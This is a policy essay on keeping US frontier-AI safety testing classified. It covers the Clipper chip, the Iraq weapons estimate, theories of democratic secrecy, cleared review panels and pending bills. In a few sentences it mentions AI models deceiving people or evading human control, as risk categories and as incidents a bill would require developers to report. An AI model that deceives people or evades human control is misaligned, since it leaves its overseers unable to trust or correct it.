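These famous cases probably make secrecy look worse than it is. When officials keep a dangerous detail quiet and nothing happens, historians have little to write about. The cases are better evidence of which parts of an argument need secrecy than of how harmful secrecy is. Even in the hydrogen bomb debate, the cleared scientists thought the government could separate the design from the facts the public needed.

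Clipper is the closest match to the NSA's hacking benchmark. Five cleared experts assessed the cipher correctly, but the system had a flaw elsewhere. A cleared panel could likewise confirm that the NSA had scored its hacking tasks properly, even if the model was dangerous in a way the benchmark doesn't cover. Blaze could look for the flaw because he had the hardware and permission to publish. Outsiders can test an AI model in much the same way once it is on sale, but before then they need the developer's agreement.

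The government held most of the secrets that the National Research Council's committee needed, and Congress had told the agencies to cooperate. Today, a law with the same wording could give a similar committee on AI access to the NSA's files, but the committee would also have to persuade companies to show it their training data and unreleased models, or Congress would have to compel them.

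## Does limiting the discussion to cleared people change its conclusions?

In other fields, restricting evidence to cleared people has misled the public and hidden mistakes, but nobody has shown that it has changed a judgement about AI. A direct test would have a cleared panel and an uncleared panel assess the same model from the same evidence. No government appears to have published such a comparison, so the evidence comes mainly from other subjects, such as the war in Iraq.

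| Possible effect | Evidence from other fields | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The group becomes less varied | Shown, because the rules exclude people | Effect on conclusions untested |
| Mistakes survive because fewer people check | Shown in several cases | Inferred |
| Insiders stop listening to outsiders | Insiders' testimony and experiments on the general public | Untested |
| The public can't contest official claims | Shown for Iraq | The public can't check the test; no false claim is known |
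| Attention moves to the risks that security agencies handle | Mostly argument | The classified test covers only hacking; the cause is unproven |

### A less varied group

Clearance rules exclude almost all foreign nationals and anyone without a sponsor. The people who remain are more likely to have worked for the armed forces, an intelligence agency or a contractor. They may worry more about a Chinese hacker using a model than about an American police force misusing it.

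Cleared people haven't always thought alike or agreed with the government, though it is reasonable to guess that they would. The scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 all had access to nuclear secrets. The cleared members of the National Research Council's encryption committee recommended a more open policy than the administration wanted.

Most members of those groups had careers outside government to return to. Disagreement is riskier for people whose jobs depend on a clearance. Daniel Ellsberg, the defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, said in an interview posted by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, that he thought people stayed silent partly because they feared for their clearances and careers, and partly because being trusted with secrets had become part of who they were. This fear could make a cleared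 group look more united than it is, even if nobody's private opinion changed.

### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

In late 1968 Ellsberg was advising Henry Kissinger, who was about to become President Nixon's national security adviser. Ellsberg warned him how receiving a batch of perhaps fifteen or twenty special clearances would affect him. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the passage from Ellsberg's memoir.

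Ellsberg said Kissinger would first feel excited, and then foolish for having written about these subjects without the secret information. Within weeks he would start to think everyone without it was a fool. Whenever an outside expert spoke, he would wonder whether the expert would give the same advice after seeing the secret files. This is so tiring that people stop listening. Kissinger would also have to hide what he knew, so he would think about what he wanted the expert to believe instead of whether the expert was right. He would become "incapable of learning from most people in the world". It would take him two or three years to notice how often the secret information was wrong.

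This account comes from one man's memoir, published more than thirty years later, but he said he had seen the effect in his superiors, his colleagues and himself. Some experimental evidence is consistent with it. In *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014), the psychologists Travers, Van Boven and Judd found that people rated the quality of government documents more highly when told the documents had been secret. The participants were members of the public, however, and an official who reads secret reports every day might become more sceptical of them.

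Officials with clearances don't always discount people without them. Matt Blaze had no clearance, but the NSA gave him the hardware in which he found the Clipper chip's flaw. Still, discounting outsiders could do more damage in AI than it did in 1968. Kissinger's secret files contained much of what the American government knew about the war, while most knowledge of how AI models behave is in companies and universities. An official who discounts a professor's work because she hasn't seen the NSA's results may be ignoring someone who understands the model better than he does. Nobody has studied whether officials working on the benchmark do this.

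### The Iraq estimate

In September 2002, members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the American intelligence agencies' joint judgement, on Iraq's weapons. The agencies wrote it in three weeks and sent it to Congress days before the vote on war, according to Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman during its later investigation.

The CIA also published an unclassified version, known as the white paper. Work on it began in May, months before anyone asked for the estimate, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. Officials later merged it with parts of the estimate. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* describes how the two texts differed.

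| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information"; probably at least 100 tonnes, possibly as much as 500 | Probably "a few hundred" tonnes |
| Chemical production | "We assess that" Iraq has restarted it | Iraq has restarted it |
| Drones | Probably meant for biological weapons, but the Air Force's intelligence director disagreed | The Air Force's disagreement is missing |
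| Biological attack | By bombs, missiles, sprayers or secret agents | The same, "including potentially against the U.S. homeland" |

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Primary Differences in the Key Judgments of the Classified National Intelligence Estimate* shows that the classified text also referred readers to a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau. The white paper left this out. Rockefeller noted that all the changes made Iraq look more dangerous. Officials said they had removed phrases like "we assess" for style, because the paper would represent the whole government. Neither the head of the CIA nor the official who oversaw the estimate could say who had added the words about the American homeland.

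There was a case for keeping some of the doubts secret, because admitting how little the agencies knew about the chemical stockpile could have shown Saddam Hussein the limits of American spying. It's much harder to see what he would have learned from the words "we assess". But the doubts remained classified, so a senator who had read the Air Force's footnote couldn't quote it when President Bush cited the drones in a televised speech that October.

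The White House approved the release of excerpts in July 2003, four months after the invasion, which let outsiders compare the two versions. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank, published its comparison in March 2004 and described "striking differences". The Senate committee reported four months later, after its staff had reviewed tens of thousands of pages and interviewed more than 200 people.

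The classified estimate was also wrong. Its main judgements were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence, according to Senate findings quoted in Kerr's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004). The Senate Intelligence Committee blamed "group think", in which analysts assumed Iraq had weapons, treated ambiguous evidence as proof and played down evidence that it had none (The Vindicator's *Senate report*). For instance, much of the equipment for making biological weapons also has medical uses, but the estimate left out the possibility that most or all of the suspicious biological work was for public health (the committee's *Explaining Uncertainties*).

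The analysts who wrote the estimate had clearances and access to secret sources, and they still made these mistakes. Uncleared people can fall into groupthink too, and many foreign governments and outside experts also believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An open debate might not have corrected the main error, but it would have shown the public that some of the government's own specialists disagreed.

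### How many legislators read it

All members of Congress could read the 92-page estimate, but it's unclear how many did. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that only six senators had read it, based on logs that readers signed. In a later newspaper survey of senators who had voted on the war, 22 said they had read it, while the offices of 38 said they hadn't or couldn't recall, according to The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*. The intelligence committee said no record existed, and a former senior aide insisted the number was below ten. The survey's figure may be too high, since by then it was embarrassing to admit voting for the war without reading the evidence.

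Many senators relied on summaries and briefings from administration officials. The Senate authorised the war by 77 votes to 23, and the House by 296 to 133.

Senators who read the estimate reached different conclusions. Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee, voted against the war and cited the dissents, especially those from the State and Energy departments (PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book*). Pat Roberts, a Republican on the same committee, concluded that Iraq had the weapons. The survey can't show how many votes would have changed if more senators had read the estimate, partly because the most sceptical senators may have been the most likely to read it.

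A secret AI assessment could have the same problem. The NSA might write that a model crossed the threshold on one set of tasks but not on another, and that its testers disagreed about which set mattered. If legislators hear only that the model is "covered", they won't know that the testers disagreed.

### Secrecy as a form of regulation

The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997), known as the Moynihan Commission after its chairman, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, explained more generally how secrecy affects decisions. Its report was unanimous, though its members ranged from Jesse Helms, a very conservative Republican senator, to John Podesta, a Democrat who had worked in the Clinton White House.

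The members described secrecy as a kind of government regulation but said that, unlike other regulation, the public can't see its extent or content. In the *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*, they accepted that some secrets save lives, but argued that too much secrecy leaves policymakers badly informed and prevents useful public debate. They also thought officials often used classification to hide policymaking, though it was meant to protect intelligence and other highly sensitive matters. In 1995 alone, officials made an estimated 3.6 million new classification decisions, almost 400,000 of them at the Top Secret level.

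That number doesn't show how many of the secrets were unnecessary. The commission's better argument was that officials have reasons to classify more than national security requires, because keeping information secret gives them power over rivals and protects them from criticism. The report also cited a 1970 defence department task force, led by the physicist Frederick Seitz, which warned that classifying technical information could do "far more harm than good by stifling critical discussion and review". This warning applies directly to a hacking benchmark, since a badly designed task can make a dangerous model look safe.

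The commission wanted a law requiring officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure before classifying anything. Twenty years later, a witness who had also testified to the commission told Congress that the government had never carried out most of the commission's recommendations, according to testimony posted by Unredacted. President Obama's 2009 order did adopt one of the commission's ideas, that officials shouldn't classify information if there is significant doubt about the need.

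### Can voters authorise secrets they can't see?

Secrecy can be undemocratic even if it leads to the right decision. In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) described a conflict within democracy. Citizens may want a policy that works only in secret, such as sending undercover police into a gang, but they can't hold officials to account for actions they can't see.

In 1996 Thompson and Amy Gutmann, another political theorist, proposed a compromise in which officials may hide the details of a policy if they disclose the policy itself and admit that they are hiding details. Citizens can then decide in advance whether the secrecy is justified, and review the details afterwards.

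Executive Order 14409 passes part of this test. Trump published it, and it states that the benchmarking process is classified. But the White House hasn't published the framework for taking part, which is closer to a policy than to an operational detail. The order also sets no date for releasing the benchmarking results to the public.

Rahul Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, doubts that such a compromise can work. Explaining why something must be secret can give part of the secret away, so officials must also judge how much they can safely explain. The public may get reasons too general to check. ONCD's vague warning of harm in the Protect Democracy lawsuit fits this prediction.

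Citizens could instead let a cleared committee in Congress check the secrets for them. Sagar objects that voters would then have to trust the committee without being able to tell whether it is doing its job. A majority from the president's party may protect him, and a majority from the other party may use secrets against him. The committee may also lack the information it needs. When a Senate committee investigated the Iraq estimate, the White House refused to hand over the relevant daily briefs written for the president. The committee therefore couldn't fully determine what policymakers had heard, as it acknowledged in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

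A later public review would avoid some of these difficulties, but the executive branch controls when documents become public. The Senate committee didn't finish comparing officials' speeches on Iraq with the intelligence until June 2008, more than five years after the invasion (Crail, *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*). Sagar concludes that democracies rely heavily on leaks, which worries him because so much then depends on the character of the leakers.

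The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska (2022) goes further in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, arguing that a government may sometimes be right to keep a secret in an emergency, but that necessity doesn't give it democratic authority to do so. Each case has to be judged separately, because a general permission to break the rules when necessary tends to grow. She contrasts her position with that of Gabriel Schoenfeld, who defends the secrecy of the wartime atomic bomb project on the grounds that a democracy's first task is to survive. Schoenfeld's argument is strong for a weapon that the country might need in the middle of a world war, but much weaker for hiding the rules of a voluntary test for a commercial product.

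Sagar's objections are also weaker for AI than for spying. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, whereas nobody outside government could check the claims about Iraqi drones against the original evidence. If officials described the threshold in words, academics could test whether a released model appeared to meet it, without waiting for the government to declassify anything.

### What closed discussions do well

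People can speak more frankly in private, where they can admit ignorance, change their minds and suggest a compromise without worrying about press coverage. Mokrosinska cites studies of the Swiss parliament and the European Council of Ministers that support this, along with other research linking public meetings to deadlock and poorer debate. Ferejohn notes in *Secret Votes and Secret Talk* that juries deliberate in private, as did the convention that wrote the American constitution.

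These examples are good arguments for private meetings, but jurors don't need security clearances, and a jury is supposed to represent the community. An AI company's engineer could speak just as frankly to a foreign professor who had signed a nondisclosure agreement. The need for candour therefore doesn't justify limiting a meeting to cleared people unless the discussion also involves classified information.

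When limiting the discussion to cleared people changes its conclusions, the reason may be that cleared experts recognise dangers outsiders would miss, as in the NNSA's nuclear tests of Claude. If a model gave a correct answer that wasn't public, they would have better reason to worry than anyone relying on unclassified tests. An open panel might reach a more reassuring but less accurate conclusion.

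Secret evidence doesn't always point towards danger, though. In the Iraq case it was weaker than the claims made in public. The encryption committee and the bird flu advisers favoured more openness even after classified briefings. An outsider who knows only that officials have seen secret evidence can't tell which way it should change her opinion.

### Has the AI agenda narrowed?

The federal government's classified benchmark tests one kind of danger. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers eight:

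- criminal uses of AI-generated content
- influence and manipulation
- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- unreliable systems
- loss of human control
- effects on jobs
- threats to people's autonomy

A benchmark for hacking doesn't need to cover employment, and some of these risks can't be tested in a laboratory. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum is a fairer comparison. It also called for tests of chemical and biological risks and of models acting on their own, so the 2026 order's pre-release review is narrower. The public also lost CAISI's assessments.

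Clearances probably didn't cause the narrowing. Alarm about Mythos's hacking ability led to the order, and officials appear to have chosen hacking first and classified the test because of it. The White House's instruction to CAISI to stop publishing wasn't a classification rule. And the Super Intelligence Force, which an intelligence chief runs, has asked for advice on dangers besides hacking.

The process could still shift officials' attention toward hacking over time. The agencies that built the benchmark all have good reasons to care about hacking. If officials regularly receive a score for hacking and nothing comparable for manipulation, they may start to judge how dangerous a model is mainly by how well it can hack. This is a prediction, because no published study has tracked how officials divide their time among AI risks.

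Some researchers think the national security framing distorts the debate. One is Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. *Mind the Gap* (2024), which she wrote with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that discussion of how AI might help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons was drawing attention away from military systems already in use, which gather intelligence, watch people and help select targets. It also warns that commercial models trained on personal data could bring new weaknesses into military systems. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Khlaaf and Myers West, adds that talk of an arms race encourages governments to accept lower safety standards than they demand of other dangerous technologies.

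Their point about military uses looks stronger after Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the defence department over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, neither of which the classified benchmark covers. But Mythos and the Hugging Face attack have also strengthened the case for taking security risks seriously.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for treating AI as a matter of national security in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AI companies were doing far too little to stop China from stealing their most important secrets, and expected the government to take a leading role in building the most advanced systems, with key researchers working in secure facilities. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compared advanced AI with nuclear weapons and called for deterrence and for controls to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists.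 Treating AI this way can bring the money, secure buildings and presidential attention that CAISI has struggled to get.

It can also extend secrecy to subjects that used to be open. Mokrosinska gives the example of European migration policy, where describing immigration as a security threat helped governments justify keeping enforcement secret. The same could happen to research on how models deceive people, if officials start to see it mainly as a way to help or hinder an enemy.

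The open debate about AI is still large. Khlaaf and Aschenbrenner reached opposite conclusions in papers that anyone can read, and outside evaluators without clearances investigated the Hugging Face attack. State legislators have held public hearings on AI risks far outside the NSA's remit. The Super Intelligence Force's coming report should help show whether the federal agenda is as broad, if the government publishes it.

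## How could more people take part without exposing secrets?

Most people outside the classified system could contribute more if the government published its rules and AI developers opened their files under confidentiality agreements. Neither step requires new clearances. Clearing more people would help mainly with material that has to stay secret, such as hacking tasks built on unpatched software flaws. As far as the public knows, only government agencies have checked those tasks.

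| | Clear more people | Publish more | Confidential access without clearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | US citizens with a sponsor | Everyone | Anyone the holder of the information accepts, including foreigners |
| What it protects | All classified material, unless somebody leaks it | Test questions, answers and detailed results | Company secrets and sensitive unclassified material |
| Main cost | Months of vetting, and secure rooms | Officials' time, and some hints to adversaries | Lighter vetting, so a greater risk of leaks |
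| How it could fail | The new people can't speak freely, or lose their access | Summaries are vague or misleading | The holder picks friendly reviewers or blocks publication |

### Laboratories that already have clearances

The quickest way to get a second opinion on the NSA's benchmark is to ask people who already have clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which contractors such as universities and nonprofits run for government agencies. The United States has 42 of them, sponsored by 12 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*.

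The federation objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It wants the defence department to appoint qualified FFRDCs as assessors and names four candidates, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts, which would limit the cost. The agencies would still make the final decision.

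This is modelled on FedRAMP, a programme in which an independent assessor checks a cloud service's security before a federal agency uses it. Cloud companies normally pay their own assessors, but FFRDCs get their money from the federal government and their agreements restrict outside work. The federation therefore argues that they have no stake in whether an AI model counts as covered.

That makes them independent of the developers but not of the government. One of the four candidates, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, works for the NSA, so it would be checking its own sponsor's work. Lincoln Laboratory would be a better choice, because its sponsor is elsewhere in the defence department. The Congressional Research Service writes only that the close relationship between a centre and its agency "is presumed" to bring benefits such as independent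 advice.

An extra assessor also takes time. If it had to examine every model, developers might wait longer for the 30-day review to begin. It could instead examine the benchmark once or twice a year, which would delay nobody and still catch a badly designed task.

In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the federation also proposes a new civilian centre to develop ways to measure and evaluate AI models for the Commerce Department. The laboratory would give the government a source of advice outside the defence department, but it would answer to Commerce, as does CAISI, which had to stop publishing its assessments.

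Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) would improve the checking without adding much variety to the people who do it. Their cleared staff are nearly all American citizens who work on government projects, so involving them would not help a campaigner or a foreign professor take part.

### Scientists, advocates and aides

A standing panel could bring in academics. The best-known example is JASON, a group of scientists that began advising the American government in 1960. It had a few dozen members at a time, mostly professors with clearances, who spent part of each summer working on technical questions for the defence department and other agencies. They chose their own new members and kept their university jobs, so a sponsor who disliked a report couldn't end anyone's career.

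In 1995 a JASON study concluded that the United States could maintain its nuclear weapons without test explosions. The full report was classified, but the public could read its conclusions in an unclassified summary. The study helped persuade President Clinton to seek a complete test ban. An AI panel could work similarly. Its members could read the NSA's hacking tasks in a secure room, then publish a few pages on whether the tasks measure what officials think they do.

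JASON's members had secure careers, but the group's funding was less secure. The defence department's research agency stopped funding JASON in 2002, after the group refused to admit new members the agency had chosen, and another defence office took over. In 2019 the department decided to end JASON's contract, and the NNSA became its sponsor. An AI panel's funding would be more secure if it had several sponsors from the start.

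It would also need regular work, since the clearance rules require a foreseeable need, which a contract and a schedule of studies would establish. Officials would have to set it up well in advance, because the model in question might be out of date by the time new members had their clearances. They would also struggle to find members. Many of the best AI researchers are foreign citizens, and many of the Americans work for developers or own shares in them.

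Campaigners might prefer the approach of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance and usually hears only the government's side. Since 2015 the law has required the court to keep a list of at least five outside experts eligible for access to classified information. When a case raises a new or important legal question, the judges normally appoint one of them to argue about privacy or explain the technology. In 2018 these experts objected to the FBI's procedures for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans, and the court largely agreed. The government published a redacted version of the ruling a year later.

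A cleared advocate in the AI review could argue that the threshold is too high, or that university laboratories deserve early access. A judge in the surveillance court must choose between two arguments, but the NSA director, who makes the decision on covered models, could ignore the advocate. A campaign group that had nominated her wouldn't know what, if anything, she had said on its behalf.

Congress could clear more of its own staff. If the House followed the Senate and let each representative have one personal aide with SCI access, it would add at most 435 people to the several million who already have clearances. The extra risk of leaks would be small, but few of those aides would know much about AI. The committees that oversee the NSA and CISA could more cheaply hire two or three technical specialists each to brief any member allowed to see the results.

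### When a clearance silences its holder

A clearance gives the government some control over the person who holds it. Officials may review what she wants to publish, and they can withdraw her access for reasons that have little to do with her conduct, as happened to employees of SentinelOne. An outsider who depends on officials for her access may soften her criticism without anyone asking her to.

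This is a good reason for some experts to refuse a clearance. But if everyone refused, only government staff and contractors would examine the secret tasks. A university could let one researcher accept a clearance while her colleagues kept publishing from open sources. The National Research Council's encryption committee similarly included three members without clearances, who could judge whether the public report made sense to somebody who hadn't heard the briefings.

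The terms of appointment can also reduce the problem. Before a panel begins, officials could agree in writing that it will publish its main conclusion and any dissents, and that reviewers may remove secret facts but not change opinions and must finish within a fixed number of days. Members could serve fixed terms, so that an early removal would be easy to notice. Congress could also give anyone whose clearance is withdrawn a right to an outside review, since the Supreme Court's opinion in *Egan* left room for such a law.

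None of these measures would fully protect a panel from a hostile administration. An agency could stop sending the panel work, and its members couldn't provide much of a check without material to review, even if they kept their clearances.

### Publishing the rules

Publishing information helps everyone at once, including people who could never get a clearance. Michelle De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, thinks developers, business customers and members of Congress should still be able to answer these questions:

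- What makes a model covered?
- How long can a review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
- Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
- What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
- What will the government tell the public, and when?

On the first question, she points to export controls. For decades the government has published unclassified limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its own methods of assessment secret. In the 1990s, American companies could fairly easily export products with 40-bit keys but needed permission for much stronger ones. They didn't have to know how the NSA broke codes. Anyone could guess from the limit that the NSA was able to break 40-bit keys, but an adversary could have worked that out from the price of computers.

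For AI, the simplest public limit is one on the amount of computing used in training. Several American proposals use 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. A developer knows before training starts how much computing it will use, so it can predict whether a review is likely.

De Mooy warns that computing power helps decide which models to look at but doesn't measure how dangerous they are. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses it to teach a smaller one, which takes only 3 × 10²⁵. The smaller model might be almost as good at hacking but fall below the American limit. She would therefore combine the limit with tests of dangerous abilities, checks for important changes after training, and a way to update the criteria. The NSA could keep its hacking tasks secret under this arrangement, as long as it described the kinds of ability that trigger a review.

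She also wants the review to have a fixed maximum length, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. Each review would end in one of a few defined outcomes, with written reasons. A developer that disagreed could appeal to a different government authority. These rules would limit officials' discretion, which is their main drawback for the government, but they wouldn't reveal anything about software flaws.

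Her third question concerns the roughly 100 organisations that had early access by August. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A rule might admit operators of large power grids if they can fix a serious flaw within a few days. Publishing the criteria wouldn't identify the partners, and a bank that had been turned down could check whether it qualified.

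Public criteria can still be unfair, but people could at least see the problem and argue about it. A requirement for a round-the-clock security team would suit a large bank but exclude the rural hospitals that the executive order is meant to help. University researchers would qualify only if finding flaws counted as a useful function.

### What the outcomes give away

De Mooy asks for annual statistics on the number of models the government reviewed, the length of the reviews and their outcomes. She also wants unclassified summaries for Congress and prompt notice when a review leads to a restriction. Intelligence agencies already publish some similar figures. Since 2014 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has issued an annual count of surveillance orders and targets without naming the targets.

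Published outcomes can reveal methods, especially when there are few of them. Surveillance statistics cover many thousands of people, but the government may review only a handful of frontier models a year. Suppose it reports that it reviewed five models, found three above the threshold, and took about ten days on each except one, which took 27. If four developers have already announced their reviews, a reader could probably match most of the outcomes to models. An adversary might then look harder at the model that took 27 days, guessing that the testers had found something unusual.

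Waiting to report until the models have been on sale for several months would work better than reporting in broad ranges, since outsiders can test the models by then. Telephone and internet companies deal with a similar problem by reporting secret surveillance orders in ranges such as 0 to 499, but any range wide enough to hide five models would be uninformative.

Restrictions on models should be disclosed faster, because keeping them secret protects little. Anthropic's customers noticed immediately when two of its models disappeared in June. A short public explanation would have revealed to an adversary that the government was worried about one model's safeguards, but it could have left out how to get past them.

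Summaries can also mislead, as the CIA's public paper on Iraq's weapons did. A summary of an AI review should therefore report disagreements among the testers. Someone with access to the full review, such as a cleared panel or an agency's inspector general, should confirm that the summary is fair. De Mooy also proposes that officials notify an inspector general or Congress whenever they fail to publish a report, and that the programme lapse if the failures continue.

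### Confidential access in Britain, Europe and American nuclear plants

Outsiders can study sensitive but unclassified information about AI if they promise to keep it confidential. METR and Redwood Research did this after the Hugging Face attack, and embedded evaluators would do the same.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, combines this approach with some vetting. In its job advertisements, it has required a basic check of identity, employment history, criminal record and the right to work in Britain. It has also strongly preferred people who could pass a counter-terrorist check, which the government uses for jobs that include handling information useful to terrorists. Only some posts require the higher clearances that give regular access to secret material.

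British civil service jobs are normally open only to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some other Europeans. UK AISI has encouraged people who don't meet these rules to apply anyway, saying it may be able to hire people of any nationality. A German scientist who couldn't see the NSA's results might therefore be able to test the same model in London. She could still have trouble with the counter-terrorist check, which normally requires applicants to have lived in Britain for three years.

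The institute publishes some of its results but keeps details of its methods confidential so that others can't manipulate the tests. In May 2024 it released scores for five models, identified only by colours. That December, it and its American counterpart published a report on OpenAI's o1 that gave scores for hacking tests without releasing the private tasks. The institute has also made its testing software, Inspect, free for anyone to use, so a professor can run her own tests with the same tools and compare her results with the published ones.

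UK AISI depends on developers' goodwill, because no law requires them to give it a model before release. A company that disliked a report could stop cooperating, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful. Its staff work for the government, so ministers could tell them to stop publishing, as the White House told CAISI to do. The work is also expensive, and UK AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI.

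The European Union has put both access and confidentiality into law. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts to advise the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models. The panel is mainly for Europeans, but the rules allow some members from elsewhere. Members must be independent of AI developers and declare their interests publicly. They don't need a clearance for ordinary work, but they must protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code, even after they leave the panel.

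If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, it can send the AI Office a formal alert. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from the developer. The Commission may appoint panel members to evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. UK AISI has no comparable powers.

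But the Commission decides whether to act on an alert, and the secrecy rules may prevent a panel member from publicly criticizing it for doing nothing. The independence requirement also excludes some of the people who know the models best. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems built solely for military or national security purposes, so the panel has no role in supervising them. There is little public evidence so far about how well the arrangement works.

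American law already has something similar for nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses them, restricts "Safeguards Information", unclassified details of a plant's defenses against attack. A person must pass a background check and have a need to know to read it, but doesn't need a clearance. Campaign groups that take part in a licensing hearing can apply for access and challenge a refusal. People who leak the information face civil or criminal penalties, which makes the promise of confidentiality stronger than an ordinary contract.

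Congress could create a similar category for AI test questions that are sensitive but unclassified. It would have to define the category narrowly. Otherwise, officials could use it to withhold documents they now have to release, and fewer people would take part.

### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, want outside auditors to have confidential access to AI companies. In June 2026 they released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft would have directed CAISI to certify the auditors. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the draft would also have moved CAISI out of NIST and authorised $100 million a year for it, ten times its present budget.

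On 23 July they introduced a bill based on this draft, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor and let it see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. The auditor would send a report to the company and the government at least every six months. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain what it had removed. If a federal or participating state attorney general thought the company had hidden too much, a senior Commerce Department official could read the full report and decide whether it had. A journalist couldn't request that review, and the bill exempts the reports from the Freedom of Information Act.

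The bill doesn't require auditors to have clearances or American citizenship. To get a licence, they would have to show they were independent of the AI industry, and the GAO would report every year on whether they were. But each developer would choose its own auditor and presumably pay it, so an auditor hoping to keep the work would have a reason to be lenient. And auditors would check the company rather than the NSA's benchmark.

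The bill comes close to answering De Mooy's question about appeals. To restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the government would have to issue a formal order stating its basis. The developer could challenge the order at a hearing and in court. Congress would receive every order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised version that would let states keep their own stricter laws. A week later she hadn't released the new text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes.

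Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June. It would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain events, such as a model evading human control or someone stealing its weights. Developers would also have to report dangerous abilities in hacking, weapons development or automated AI research. The department would set the thresholds for covered models by regulation, after consulting academics and other experts as it thought appropriate. Agencies normally publish regulations, so this could give the public the kind of threshold De Mooy wants.

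The incident reports themselves would reach very few people. The department would inform ten members of Congress: the four party leaders and the chairs of six committees. It would have to do so within 30 days, or within 48 hours if there were an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. The committees' senior minority members aren't included, so a party without a majority in either chamber would have only two of the ten places. The bill exempts the reports from federal and state disclosure laws, and generally stops governments from using them to regulate the company. Companies might report more candidly as a result, but a campaign group might never hear that an incident had happened. The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

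The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* relies much more on clearances. The bill, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department run compulsory classified tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The tests would be much broader than the NSA's benchmark, covering loss of control, deception and threats to civil liberties as well as attacks on infrastructure.

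The bill also calls for "classified, independent third-party assessments" where feasible. It doesn't specify who would sponsor the assessors for clearances or what they could publish. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including a summary of the test results, and update the plan every year. The bill doesn't require a public version.

Senator Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor of S 2938 in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). In September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote after AI agents broke into public websites, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

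Neither chamber appears to have voted on any of these bills. None of the three introduced bills would require the White House to publish its testing framework or the NSA to describe its threshold, although both could do so without a new law.

Any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump could still veto what they pass. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier AI safety laws and sees some support for them in both parties, but considers their scope and timing uncertain.
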